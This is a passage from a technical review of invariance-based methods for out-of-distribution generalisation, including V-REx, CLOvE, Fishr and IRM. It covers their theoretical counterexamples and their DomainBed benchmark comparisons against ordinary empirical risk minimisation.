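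V-REx also did better than IRM and ERM on simulated robot-control tasks. The agent received noisy readings of its state, plus a cleaner copy of one or two of them. Krueger and colleagues multiplied the copy by 1 or 2 in training and by 3 in the test, so it would mislead an agent that relied on it. They chose the penalty settings on a separate task. But on four standard image datasets, V-REx, IRM and ERM performed about equally well when the researchers chose settings without using the test data.

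Timing matters for both penalties. Krueger and colleagues got the best results on coloured digits by increasing the penalty after the network had learned useful features but before it memorised the training examples. Once the network has memorised the training examples, these penalties have little effect, as is also true of group DRO. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) trained the weight of an IRM-type penalty together with the network, and their method did better than its earlier version in most of their tests.

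### CLOvE: calibration in every environment

A classifier is *calibrated* if its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, among patients it gives a 90% chance of being ill, 90% should be ill. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, imagine a classifier whose 90% predictions are right 85% of the time in one hospital and 95% of the time in another. With equal numbers of these patients from each hospital, the classifier looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. But patients with the same score are ill more often in one hospital than in the other, which suggests that the score depends on an unstable feature.

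Wald and colleagues call a binary classifier invariant if each score corresponds to the same frequency of positive cases in every training environment. They proved that a classifier calibrated in every training environment is invariant, and that replacing an invariant classifier's scores with the shared frequencies of positive cases calibrates it in every environment without increasing its squared error.

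Their penalty, *Calibration Loss Over Environments* (CLOvE), adds up a measure of calibration error over the environments:

$$R_{\text{CLOvE}} = \sum_e \frac{1}{m_e^2} \sum_{i,j \in D^e} (c_i - s_i)(c_j - s_j)\, k(s_i, s_j)$$

$D^e$ is the data from environment $e$, and $m_e$ is the number of examples in it. For each example $i$, $s_i$ is the classifier's confidence in its answer, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The kernel $k$ compares two confidence levels, and common choices give more weight to pairs with similar confidence. If the classifier is too confident at some level, the differences $c_i - s_i$ there are negative on average, so their products add up, whereas the products cancel out if the classifier is calibrated.

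If every patient in the hospital example has a score of 0.9, the kernel is constant and can be set to 1. The average difference is −0.05 in one hospital and +0.05 in the other. Each hospital adds 0.0025 to the penalty, but the same calculation on the pooled data gives zero.

Like invariance, calibration alone does not make a classifier useful, so the objective still needs the ordinary loss. For linear classifiers with normally distributed features, Wald and colleagues proved that calibration in enough varied environments forces the weights on spurious features to zero. The proof requires more than twice as many environments as spurious features, so ten spurious features would require at least 21 environments. It also assumes unlimited data, and the paper presents the result as motivation for the method rather than a full justification.

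Calibration error can also help developers choose between trained models. Wald and colleagues trained 300 models on coloured digits with ERM, IRM and CLOvE, under various settings. The average calibration error on held-out data from the training environments correlated at −0.92 with accuracy under reversed colours. The correlation for the IRMv1 penalty was −0.59. A developer could compute either measure without seeing the reversed colours.

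The main experiments used WILDS, a collection of datasets with real changes in conditions. Wald and colleagues used CLOvE to fine-tune the upper layers of models already trained by other methods. For ERM models that classified land use in satellite images, accuracy in the worst unseen region rose from 32.6% to 44.2%. For those that detected tumours, accuracy at an unseen hospital rose from 66.7% to 75.8%. The second gain is less certain, because the original models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points over four runs.

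Wald and colleagues also adjusted the outputs of the satellite models with a single increasing function, chosen to minimise the squared error in the worst training environment. This achieved part of the improvement without changing the network, raising accuracy in the worst region to 37.2%.

### Fishr: equal spread of gradients

Every training example has its own gradient, which shows how changing each weight in the network would affect the loss on that example. Earlier methods compared the average gradient in each environment. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2021), in *Fishr*, compared the variance instead, because two environments can have the same average gradient while their examples disagree to very different degrees. For environment $e$ with $n_e$ examples, the variance is

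$$v_e = \frac{1}{n_e - 1} \sum_{i=1}^{n_e} \left(g_e^i - g_e\right)^2$$

Here $g_e^i$ is the gradient for example $i$ and $g_e$ is the average gradient in the environment. The calculation treats each weight separately, so $v_e$ is a list with one variance per weight. The penalty measures how far these lists are from their average over the $m$ environments, $\bar v$:

$$R_{\text{Fishr}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_e \left\| v_e - \bar v \right\|^2$$

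Fishr is closely related to V-REx. In a binary classifier, the bias is a constant added to the output before its conversion to a probability, and its gradient is the predicted probability minus the label. The average square of this gradient is the mean squared error, so matching it across environments matches a form of risk. The gradient for the weight on feature $k$ is the same error multiplied by the feature's value. If each feature is either present or absent, the penalty therefore compares, for each feature, the risks among examples that have it. Ramé and colleagues describe Fishr as a version of V-REx that adapts to the features. The correspondence with risk matching is exact only when the average gradient is zero, which is roughly true at the end of training.

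The variance also approximates the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the loss rises as the weights move from their current values. If the loss is flat in one environment and steep in another, a small change in the weights can barely affect the loss in the first but raise it substantially in the second. On coloured digits, the cosine similarity between the gradient variances and the curvatures was above 0.99, where 1 means exactly proportional. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that one step of the approximation holds only under strong assumptions.

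On Coloured MNIST, with settings tuned for IRM, Fishr reached 71.2% test accuracy, compared with 67.2% for V-REx and 65.6% for IRM. In a version without label noise, the spurious feature was not the better predictor in training. V-REx and a Fishr penalty on the last layer alone still improved on ERM, both reaching 95.3% against its 91.8%, while IRM fell to 82.2%.

Ramé and colleagues also tested Fishr on DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets. When they chose the settings using data from the test environment, Fishr's average accuracy was 70.8%, against 68.7% for ERM. About three quarters of that advantage came from Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, Fishr averaged 71.1% and ERM 70.5%.

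### When the amount of noise changes

These criteria can conflict, as the three-variable example from *Invariant Risk Minimization* shows. In this example, $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, and the noise in $Y$ has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The invariant predictor, $\hat{Y} = X_1$, has risks of 10 and 20, whose variance is 25. The predictor $\hat{Y} = X_2$ has a risk of 1 in both environments, so the variance of its risks is zero.

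V-REx therefore favours $X_2$ over $X_1$ at every penalty weight. The only linear predictor with equal risks is $\hat{Y} = X_2$. ERM already gives $X_2$ a coefficient of 15/16, and increasing the V-REx penalty moves that coefficient towards 1. The IRMv1 penalty, by contrast, is zero for $X_1$ but not for $X_2$.

Krueger and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a general version of this model. Equal risks force the predictor to ignore $X_2$ if only the noise in $X_2$ changes between environments, and to ignore $X_1$ if only the noise in $Y$ changes. In the example the spread of $X_1$ changes too, but the result is the same. Their experimental results fit this analysis. In one test with varying noise in $Y$, the average squared error in the weights on effects was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM. When the noise in the effects varied instead, both methods had errors below 0.01.

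They tried to correct for the noise by subtracting the variance of $Y$ in each environment from the risk, but this did not solve the problem. The example suggests that the correction failed because a predictor that always outputs 0 then has an adjusted risk of zero in both environments, so it counts as perfectly balanced.

We can apply the other criteria to the same two predictors. CLOvE is a method for classifiers, so the calibration row in the table instead gives the average squared gap between a prediction and the mean outcome for that prediction, summed over the environments. The Fishr row uses squared loss and the gradients for two weights and a bias.

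| Criterion | $\hat{Y} = X_1$ | $\hat{Y} = X_2$ | Lower for |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1: squared gradients for rescaling | 0 | 8 | $X_1$ |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.07 | $X_1$ |
| V-REx: variance of risks | 25 | 0 | $X_2$ |
| Fishr: differences in gradient variance | 3,672,800 | 2,000 | $X_2$ |
| Group DRO: highest risk | 20 | 1 | $X_2$ |

The first two criteria compare average outcomes, and the amount of noise in $Y$ does not change how those averages depend on $X_1$. The other three depend on the size of the errors. A stricter form of calibration, which Wald and colleagues use for regression, also requires the predicted variance of $Y$ to be correct. The predictor based on $X_1$ would fail that test because no single variance fits both environments.

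The better choice depends on how the data change after training. If the variance of the noise in $Y$ rises to 100, the risk of $\hat{Y} = X_1$ rises to 100 while that of $\hat{Y} = X_2$ stays at 1. If instead the noise in $Y$ has variance 10 and $X_2$ becomes $-Y$ plus noise, the risk of $\hat{Y} = X_1$ is 10 and that of $\hat{Y} = X_2$ is 81. V-REx protects against larger versions of the changes seen in training, so it does not protect against this second shift, because the link from $Y$ to $X_2$ did not change in training.

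Comparing risks can also mislead when the loss does not track performance well. Slavutsky and Benjamini note that this often happens in networks trained for verification, where a large change in loss may barely affect how well the network separates classes.

### Comparing gradients in language models

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) later applied gradient comparison to language models in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*. They trained an older model, LLaMA-2-7B, to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, and wanted it to learn the logic of a problem without depending on the subject matter. The stronger model therefore extracted each training problem's logical structure and wrote versions of the problem about mathematics, medicine, law and science. These four subjects served as the environments.

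Their method changes the training updates directly and adds no penalty to the loss. For each weight $d$ it computes the average gradient on each subject's version, then the variance $V_d$ of these gradients across the subjects. It multiplies the overall average gradient by

$$M_d = e^{-\tau V_d}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly disagreement reduces the update. A weight whose gradients agree gets the full update. When $\tau V_d = 1$, the weight gets 37% of it, and when $\tau V_d = 3$, it gets 5%. Fishr, by contrast, compares how much gradients vary between examples within each environment.

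The model answered 79.4% of questions correctly on unfamiliar subjects in ARB, a benchmark of advanced reasoning problems, compared with 65.1% for ordinary training, 69.1% for IRM and 69.8% for V-REx. Training on all four versions without reducing any updates gave 75.1%, so much of the gain came from the rewritten problems, and the reduction added about four points. Each pass through the data took 4.6 hours, twice as long as ordinary training.

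Environments made this way can also inflate test accuracy. When Cheng and colleagues let versions of the same problem appear in both the training and test data, accuracy rose to 89.2%, because the model could partly recognise problems it had seen in another form.

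## Counterexamples that show what invariant risk minimisation assumes

Coloured MNIST is an easy case because it has only one spurious feature, with only two values, both of which occur often in both training environments. A photograph of a cow contains many background cues, such as grass, sky and fences, and photographs from a new country can combine them in ways that no training photograph does. Several theorists therefore studied what IRM does in harder cases, and some of their results also apply to V-REx.

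### A model with many spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two groups of features:

$$z_{\text{inv}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad z_{\text{env}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The *invariant features* $z_{\text{inv}}$ have the same mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ for a given label in every environment. The *environmental features* $z_{\text{env}}$ are spurious because their mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment $e$. The developer sees only a mixture of the two groups, although a suitable function could separate them. In this model, data from each environment is unlimited, so any failure comes from the training objective rather than a shortage of examples.

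Suppose the mixture is linear, with $m$ training environments and $k$ environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that if $m > k$, then except in special cases, every useful linear solution that satisfies the IRM constraint ignores the environmental features. If $m \leq k$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, the best solution uses the environmental features.

Suppose there are two training countries and two environmental features, grass and blue sky, both with variance 1. For cows, the features average (3, 1) in one country and (1, 2) in the other. For camels, the signs are reversed. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but the sum "grass plus twice sky" averages 5 for cows in both countries, with the same spread. The best classifier based on this sum is the same in both countries, so the sum passes as an invariant feature.

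The sum is also a very good predictor, classifying 98.7% of the pictures correctly on its own. The animal's shape, the only true invariant feature, classifies 84.1% correctly if it has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the two together reach 99.3%. IRM selects the most accurate predictor that satisfies its constraint, so it selects the one that uses both. In a new country where the cow averages are (−3, −1), that predictor is right only 5.1% of the time, while shape alone is still right 84.1% of the time.

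A third training country with averages of (2, 2) removes the problem. The sum averages 6 there, and no other weighting of grass and sky gives the same average in all three countries. In general, each environment imposes one condition on the $k$ weights, which can satisfy up to $k$ such conditions.

When the amount of noise also varies between environments, $k + 1$ environments are not quite enough. For example, a single environmental feature might have mean 1 and variance 1 in one country and mean 2 and variance 3 in another. Adding 0.414 times this feature to the shape feature gives a sum with the same best classifier in both countries, and with accuracies of 90% and 93%. IRM would select this sum over shape alone, even though there are two environments and only one environmental feature. The theorem excludes this case with a noise condition that can hold only when there are at least $k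 + 2$ environments.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested the prediction on simulated data with three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the environmental ones 99.8%, until the experimenters reversed the environmental means. With fewer than six training environments, IRM failed under reversal just as ERM did. With more than six it did far better, and with exactly six it occasionally found the invariant solution. The theorem from *Invariant Risk Minimization* requires more than nine environments here and does not establish what happens with fewer. Training was unstable even in this simple setting and often ended at the ERM solution unless the experimenters carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

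V-REx has the same weakness. In the example with two countries, a classifier based on the sum has equal risk in both, so the variance of the risks is zero and no penalty weight will rule out that classifier.

Real datasets usually have few environments and many background cues, so the condition $m > k$ looks hard to meet, though less so if the cues vary together. For instance, if climate determines both grass and sky, a few countries may be enough to rule out both, provided that climate affects them in the same way in new countries.

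### Predictors that are invariant only near the training data

In the linear case, each new environment rules out some of the remaining spurious solutions. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that this reasoning fails for non-linear representations, which can treat familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds differently.

One counterexample is a representation defined using a ball around the mean of the environmental features for each label in each training environment. If an example's environmental features fall inside one of the balls, the representation outputs only the invariant features. Otherwise it outputs both the invariant and environmental features, and the classifier uses them as ERM would.

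With many environmental features, almost all the training examples are inside the balls. For 100 such features with variance 1 and balls of radius 14.1, the theorem's bound implies that fewer than four training examples in a million fall outside. On the rest, the predictor is identical to the best invariant one. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks roughly with the square of the fraction of examples outside, so it is close to zero. The variance of the error rates across environments is also tiny, so V-REx does not detect the problem either.

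The predictor can change its behaviour even when a new environment isn't very different from the training ones. With ten training environments, if the new mean is at least 19.1 from the centre of every ball, fewer than one new example in 100,000 falls inside a ball, so the predictor acts like ERM on nearly all the new data. For comparison, two means drawn at random from a 100-dimensional standard normal distribution are typically about 14.1 apart. If the new environment also reverses the training correlations strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

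Reversal alone does not cause this failure. If cows and camels swap backgrounds in a new country, each background already appeared in training with the other animal. All of these backgrounds lie inside the balls, where the predictor does not use them. The same is true of Coloured MNIST, where the test digits are still red or green.

The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training finds it. The objective slightly favours this predictor over the invariant one, because the ERM solution has a lower loss on the few examples outside the balls. An ordinary dataset would probably contain no such examples, and then nothing in the data could distinguish the two predictors. Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded that IRM offers no fundamental improvement over ERM here. It works reliably only if the training environments nearly cover the possible ones, in which case they expect ERM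 or group DRO to do just as well.

### A spurious predictor that passes the gradient test

IRMv1 can fail even when environments overlap completely. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced Coloured MNIST to two bits and found that IRMv1's gradient penalty can accept a predictor that the full IRM problem rejects.

The label $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first bit, $X_1$, represents the digit's shape and is a copy of $Y$ that is flipped with probability $\alpha$. The second bit, $X_2$, represents colour and is flipped with probability $\beta_e$, which depends on the environment. Coloured MNIST corresponds to $\alpha = 0.25$, with $\beta_e$ equal to 0.1 and 0.2 in training. For those values, IRM and its gradient version both yield the predictor that uses only shape.

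Now suppose that shape is more reliable, with $\alpha = 0.1$, and that $\beta_e$ is 0.2 and 0.25 in the two training environments. Consider predictors of the form $f = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, and write $a = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1 - 2\beta_e$ for the correlations of shape and colour with the label. With squared error, the gradient that IRMv1 penalises is zero when

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2ab_e = w_1a + w_2b_e$$

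Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for the other leaves

$$2w_1w_2a = w_2$$

One way to satisfy this is $w_2 = 0$. Then $w_1$ is either $a$, which gives the invariant predictor $0.8X_1$, or zero. But if $w_2$ is not zero, the equation requires

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a} = 0.625, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}} \approx \pm 0.33$$

The positive solution uses colour and has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor, so the gradient version of IRM selects it. The table gives the loss (half the mean squared error) in each environment, including a test environment where colour predicts the wrong label 90% of the time.

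| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Loss, $\beta_e = 0.2$ | Loss, $\beta_e = 0.25$ | Loss, $\beta_e = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper reports 0.28 for ERM in the test environment, but its predictor gives 0.30. Increasing the penalty moves the solution away from ERM in the wrong direction, towards relying more on colour.

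The gradient test does not detect this because errors can cancel within an environment. When shape and colour both indicate +1, the predictor outputs 0.96, but the average label is 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second. When shape indicates +1 and colour −1, it outputs 0.29, but the average labels are 0.38 and 0.50. Its outputs are too high when the features agree and too low when they disagree. Multiplying every output by the same number cannot correct both errors, and their effects on the gradient cancel exactly. Full IRM allows any classifier on top of the representation, including one that adjusts each output separately. The best adjustments differ between the environments, so the predictor does not satisfy full IRM.

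More environments of the same kind would not help, because the gradient is a linear function of $\beta_e$, so if it is zero at two values it is zero at all of them. The gradient version still yields this predictor as long as the average $\beta_e$ in training is below about 0.29.

With squared error, the extra solutions exist only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854, that is, when the stable feature predicts the label well. Coloured MNIST, the method's best-known test, has 25% label noise, which falls between these values, so the problem could not appear there. For the logistic loss commonly used in classification, a similar failure occurs when $\alpha$ is below about 0.077.

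The practical damage here is limited because all three trained predictors give the same answer as shape. Each is still right 90% of the time in the test environment, and only their confidence is worse. Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on a matching version of Coloured MNIST, 100 times with random settings. IRMv1 lost the advantage over ERM that it had on the original task, but its test loss was about the same as ERM's, whereas the calculation would suggest a worse one. The failure became clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model.

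Solving the full IRM problem would remove this difficulty but leave others. One is that the loss can change between environments even when the relation between feature and label does not. Kamath and colleagues constructed a case with two invariant features, each of which predicts the label in the same way wherever it is informative. IRM chooses the one that is informative more often in training. In some new environments, that feature is almost always 0 and predicts nothing, while the other works as well as before.

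Exact invariance is also fragile in finite samples. In one example from Kamath and colleagues, three environments all had $\alpha = 0.25$, and the gradient constraint gave the right answer. They then changed the flip probabilities by at most 0.005 to imitate sampling error. After that, the only predictor that satisfied the constraint exactly was a useless one that output 0 for every input. IRMv1 with a moderate penalty was hardly affected, but a large enough penalty led abruptly to the same useless predictor. Because IRMv1 also needs a strong penalty to remove spurious features, the range of suitable penalties can be narrow.

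### When IRM has an advantage over ERM

Despite these failures, IRM may still do better than ERM in some cases. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared how much data the two methods need and found that the result depends on how the spurious correlation arises.

Under covariate shift, both methods aim for the same predictor. Suppose a developer chooses from a finite set of $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidate predictors that includes the right one, and wants a risk within $\nu$ of the best possible with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For ERM, it is enough to have more than

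$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

examples, where $L$ is an upper limit on the loss. For IRM with a large set of candidates, the formula has a 4 in place of the 2. With a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, that is a difference of about 4%. These are amounts that suffice, not the least that would do, but they give no reason to prefer IRM.

IRM has an advantage when the spurious feature is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it. In these cases ERM converges to the wrong predictor, even with unlimited data. Ahuja and colleagues proved that, for linear and polynomial models, an approximate form of IRM gets close to the right predictor. Getting within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of it takes a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the distance takes 16 times as much data.

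The proof assumes that the environments are sufficiently varied, and the number required grows quickly with the complexity of the model. A polynomial of degree $p$ in $n$ inputs requires on the order of $n^p$ environments. A cubic in ten inputs would need about a thousand, far more than any developer is likely to have.

Experiments on four versions of Coloured MNIST, with between 1,000 and 60,000 training examples, agreed with the theory. In the covariate-shift version, colour was linked to digit by selecting which pictures to include, without adding label noise, and neither IRM nor ERM was consistently better. IRM did better in the other three versions, where colour was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with the label noise, or both. The hidden cause was the hardest case. IRM's error there was 45%, only slightly better than guessing, while ERM's was 70%.

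When people label photographs by looking at them, the picture causes the label, and the label usually has no effect on the background. Ahuja and colleagues note that many datasets may therefore lack the kind of spurious feature that made Coloured MNIST favourable to IRM.

### Overlap and the information bottleneck

Classification has a further difficulty when the stable features completely determine the label. Suppose shape $X_1$ is +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, while background $X_2$, also +1 or −1, matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. A classifier that uses the sign of $X_1 + X_2/2$ makes no mistakes in training, because the background term is too small to change the sign. No other classifier has a lower error rate in either environment, so this one satisfies the invariance condition.

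If the background stays between −1 and +1, the classifier keeps working however the correlation changes. But if a new environment has backgrounds of −4 for cows and +4 for camels, the classifier gets every picture wrong. It fails only when the spurious feature takes values outside the range seen in training (a lack of overlap).

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) proposed IB-IRM, which adds a second requirement to invariance. Among predictors that do equally well, it selects the one whose representation carries the least information, measured by entropy. Entropy is higher when a representation has more values that occur often. With equal numbers of cows and camels, $X_1$ has an entropy of 1 bit. The sum $X_1 + X_2/2$ has four possible values, and its entropy is about 1.47 bits in the first environment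 and 1.72 in the second. Both classify the training data perfectly, so IB-IRM selects $X_1$, which is shape alone. For neural networks, the method penalises the variance of the representation, which is easier to compute than entropy.

The repair removes the need for overlap in the spurious features but not in the stable ones. If new animals have shapes outside the training range, many boundaries between the classes fit the training data equally well, and neither invariance nor low entropy is enough to identify the right one. Linear regression depends less on this overlap, because a limited range of inputs can determine a straight line everywhere.

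The entropy requirement helps little on its own when labels are noisy, as in Coloured MNIST. Colour predicts the training labels better than shape does and carries no more information than shape, so the invariance penalty is still needed to exclude it.

### How many environments and examples are enough?

The counts above are for predictors that must work in every possible environment. Fewer training environments can suffice if new environments come from the same source. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) assumes that environments are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and that at least one available classifier has a tolerable error in all of them, for example at most 30%. The goal is to find a classifier whose error stays below a chosen threshold in all but a small fraction of new environments.

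They showed that the required number depends on the *domain shattering dimension*, which is the size of the largest collection of environments such that, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some available classifier does well on one group and badly on the other. When the dimension is large, success in the training environments can be weak evidence of success in the rest. If every classifier is below the threshold in every environment, the dimension is zero and the developer needs no data.

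The dimension is at most on the order of $d\log(1/\alpha)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is, and $\alpha$ is the margin between doing well and doing badly. The method behind the result minimises the highest error among the training environments, as group DRO does, and includes no balancing penalty. It may use spurious features as long as they don't push the error above the threshold. The result is compatible with the failures that Rosenfeld and colleagues found, because the guarantee from Dwork and colleagues doesn't cover environments that their distribution rarely or never produces.

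*Rural Readiness* (2026) gives a method that needs fewer labelled examples in total than the method Dwork and colleagues analysed, but its classifier fails in a somewhat higher share of new environments. The number of environments it needs still depends on the domain shattering dimension, so more labels from the same few environments cannot replace data from new ones. Unlabelled data from additional environments can replace some of the labelling.

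Experiments partly support collecting more environments. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) reports tests on three image collections with one, two or three training environments, and with six made by mixing the image statistics of pairs. The difference between the error in the new environment and the average training error generally shrank as the number of training environments rose, except for photographs in one collection and clip art in another. This difference can also shrink because the training error rises, so a smaller difference does not necessarily mean better accuracy in the new environment.

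*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) gives an incorrect formula for the number of examples needed per environment. According to the formula, this number falls to a fixed minimum as the number of environments grows. The proof assumes that one classifier fitted to the pooled data has a total training error no higher than that of separate classifiers fitted to each environment, but its error is actually at least as high. If two environments have opposite labels for the same inputs, any single classifier has an average error of 50%, yet the claimed bound on its excess error falls to zero as the data grow.

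### The assumptions behind the guarantees

IRM needs recorded environments to begin with, since pooled data alone cannot in general reveal which features are stable. Its guarantees then depend on the following conditions:

- There are enough environments. In the linear Gaussian model they must outnumber the spurious features, by at least two if the noise varies as well.
- The environments are diverse. The spurious relations must change in enough independent ways that no combination of spurious features looks stable.
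- The environments overlap. New values of the stable features must fall within the range seen in training if the task is classification, and non-linear models also need training data near the backgrounds they will meet.
- A stable relation exists, predicts the label well enough to be useful, and stays the same after deployment.
- The method can learn that relation from the available data. The representation must be able to express it, and the penalty must reject the spurious alternatives without also rejecting the right predictor because of sampling error.

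## Tests with real environments

A developer can seldom check the conditions on which IRM's guarantees depend, so the practical test is whether the penalties raise accuracy in hospitals, places or populations the model has not seen. For years the answer was unclear, because researchers tested each new method with different datasets, networks and ways of tuning.

### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared 14 methods under equal conditions. Their software, DomainBed, covers seven image collections. Two consist of digits: Coloured MNIST and a version of MNIST with rotated digits. The other five are:

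- PACS, with seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches
- VLCS, with five kinds of object in photographs from four older datasets
- Office-Home, with 65 kinds of object in art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs
- Terra Incognita, the camera-trap pictures that Beery and colleagues collected
- DomainNet, a larger collection of objects in several styles.

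Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one environment at a time for testing and trained on the rest. For each test environment, they tried 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight, for every method. They ran the whole study three times with new data splits and starting weights, training 58,000 models in all. For the five non-digit collections, they started from ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network already trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs.

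The table gives the average accuracy over all seven collections for three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations. CORAL penalizes differences between environments in the means and covariances of the network's features.

| Method | Settings chosen on training environments | Settings chosen on a left-out training environment | Settings chosen on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
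| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 65.6% | 60.6% | 68.2% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |

IRM, V-REx and group DRO had lower averages than ERM in every column. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. They concluded that no method beat it by more than one point, although CORAL led by 1.8 points in the middle column.

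Their ERM also averaged 81.9% on four of the collections, slightly above the 81.6% average for the best published competitor on each. Much of its strong performance came from the network. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one had a larger effect than any penalty. It raised ERM's average by 3.7 points overall, and by about five points on the five collections where the network changed.

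### Choosing settings without the test environment

The table's columns differ in what the developer has to know to choose the settings. *Training-environment validation* picks the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments. *Leave-one-environment-out validation* trains on all but one of the training environments, measures accuracy on the one left out, and repeats this for each training environment. *Test-environment validation* uses labelled examples from the test environment, which a developer would normally lack, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included it only for reference.

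The choice matters most on Coloured MNIST. These figures average over all three test environments, so they are not comparable with the results in the original IRM paper.

| Method | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-environment-out validation | Test-environment validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5% | 36.7% | 57.8% |
| IRM | 52.0% | 40.3% | 67.7% |
| V-REx | 51.8% | 36.9% | 67.0% |

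IRM and V-REx beat ERM by more than nine points when the settings were chosen using labelled test data, but by half a point or less when they were chosen using held-out training data.

Colour predicts the label better than shape does in the two training environments, but the colours are reversed in the test environment. Held-out examples from the training environments therefore favour a model that relies on colour, and a penalty that stops the model from using colour scores badly on them. Holding out one whole training environment for validation does not help, because that leaves only one for training, so the penalty has nothing to compare, and colour also predicts the label well in the environment left out.

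Ties with ERM are hard to interpret because most of the methods behave like ERM under some settings, for example when the penalty weight is close to zero. If a method scores the same as ERM, the penalty may be useless, or tuning may have chosen settings that nearly disable it.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that any such rule assumes something about how new environments relate to old ones. One candidate rule is to rank models by their calibration error, as Wald and colleagues did.

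A few labelled examples from the new environment would make the choice easier. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, worked out how many are needed in linear regression. In their illustration, a doctor wants to predict skin cancer in a new group of patients with different skin tones. The causes of the disease are safe to use, but one symptom looks different in the new group and another might. This leaves two candidate predictors, one with the symptom that might differ and one without, and the doctor can train both on plentiful data from earlier patients.

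Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the candidates' risks in the new group, $K$ the number of candidates and $n$ the number of labelled examples from the new group. If the earlier data is large enough and resembles the new inputs closely enough, a suitable method can match the better candidate when $\Delta$ is at least on the order of

$$\frac{\log K}{n}$$

If the difference $\Delta$ between candidates is much smaller than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, no method can reliably choose the better one. Halving the difference therefore doubles the number of examples needed. Ordinary cross-validation may need a difference on the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 examples and ignoring constants, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01. Kostin and colleagues also showed that large changes in the data produce large differences between candidates, so knowledge of causes is most useful when the new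 environment is very unlike the old ones.

### Comparisons since 2025

ERM remains hard to beat on the DomainBed collections, and a better pretrained network can improve accuracy as much as a better training objective. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracy over PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, with settings chosen on the training environments. With ResNet-50, ERM scores 59.8%, Fishr 60.8% and IRM 52.2%. With DeiT-S, a newer type of network, ERM scores 61.9%, although on the camera-trap pictures of Terra Incognita it scores 42.0%, against 47.2% with ResNet-50.

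IRM's results vary a lot between studies. On the same four collections, ERM's average in the 2021 DomainBed results is almost identical, but IRM trails it by about 2.4 points instead of 7.6.

Some methods beat ERM on these collections. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that Fishr beat it on all the harder ones, but with settings chosen using the test environment. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that combining several trained models, by averaging their weights or pooling their predictions, also outperforms ERM. Its experiments combined 18 models, and neither way of combining them requires a penalty.

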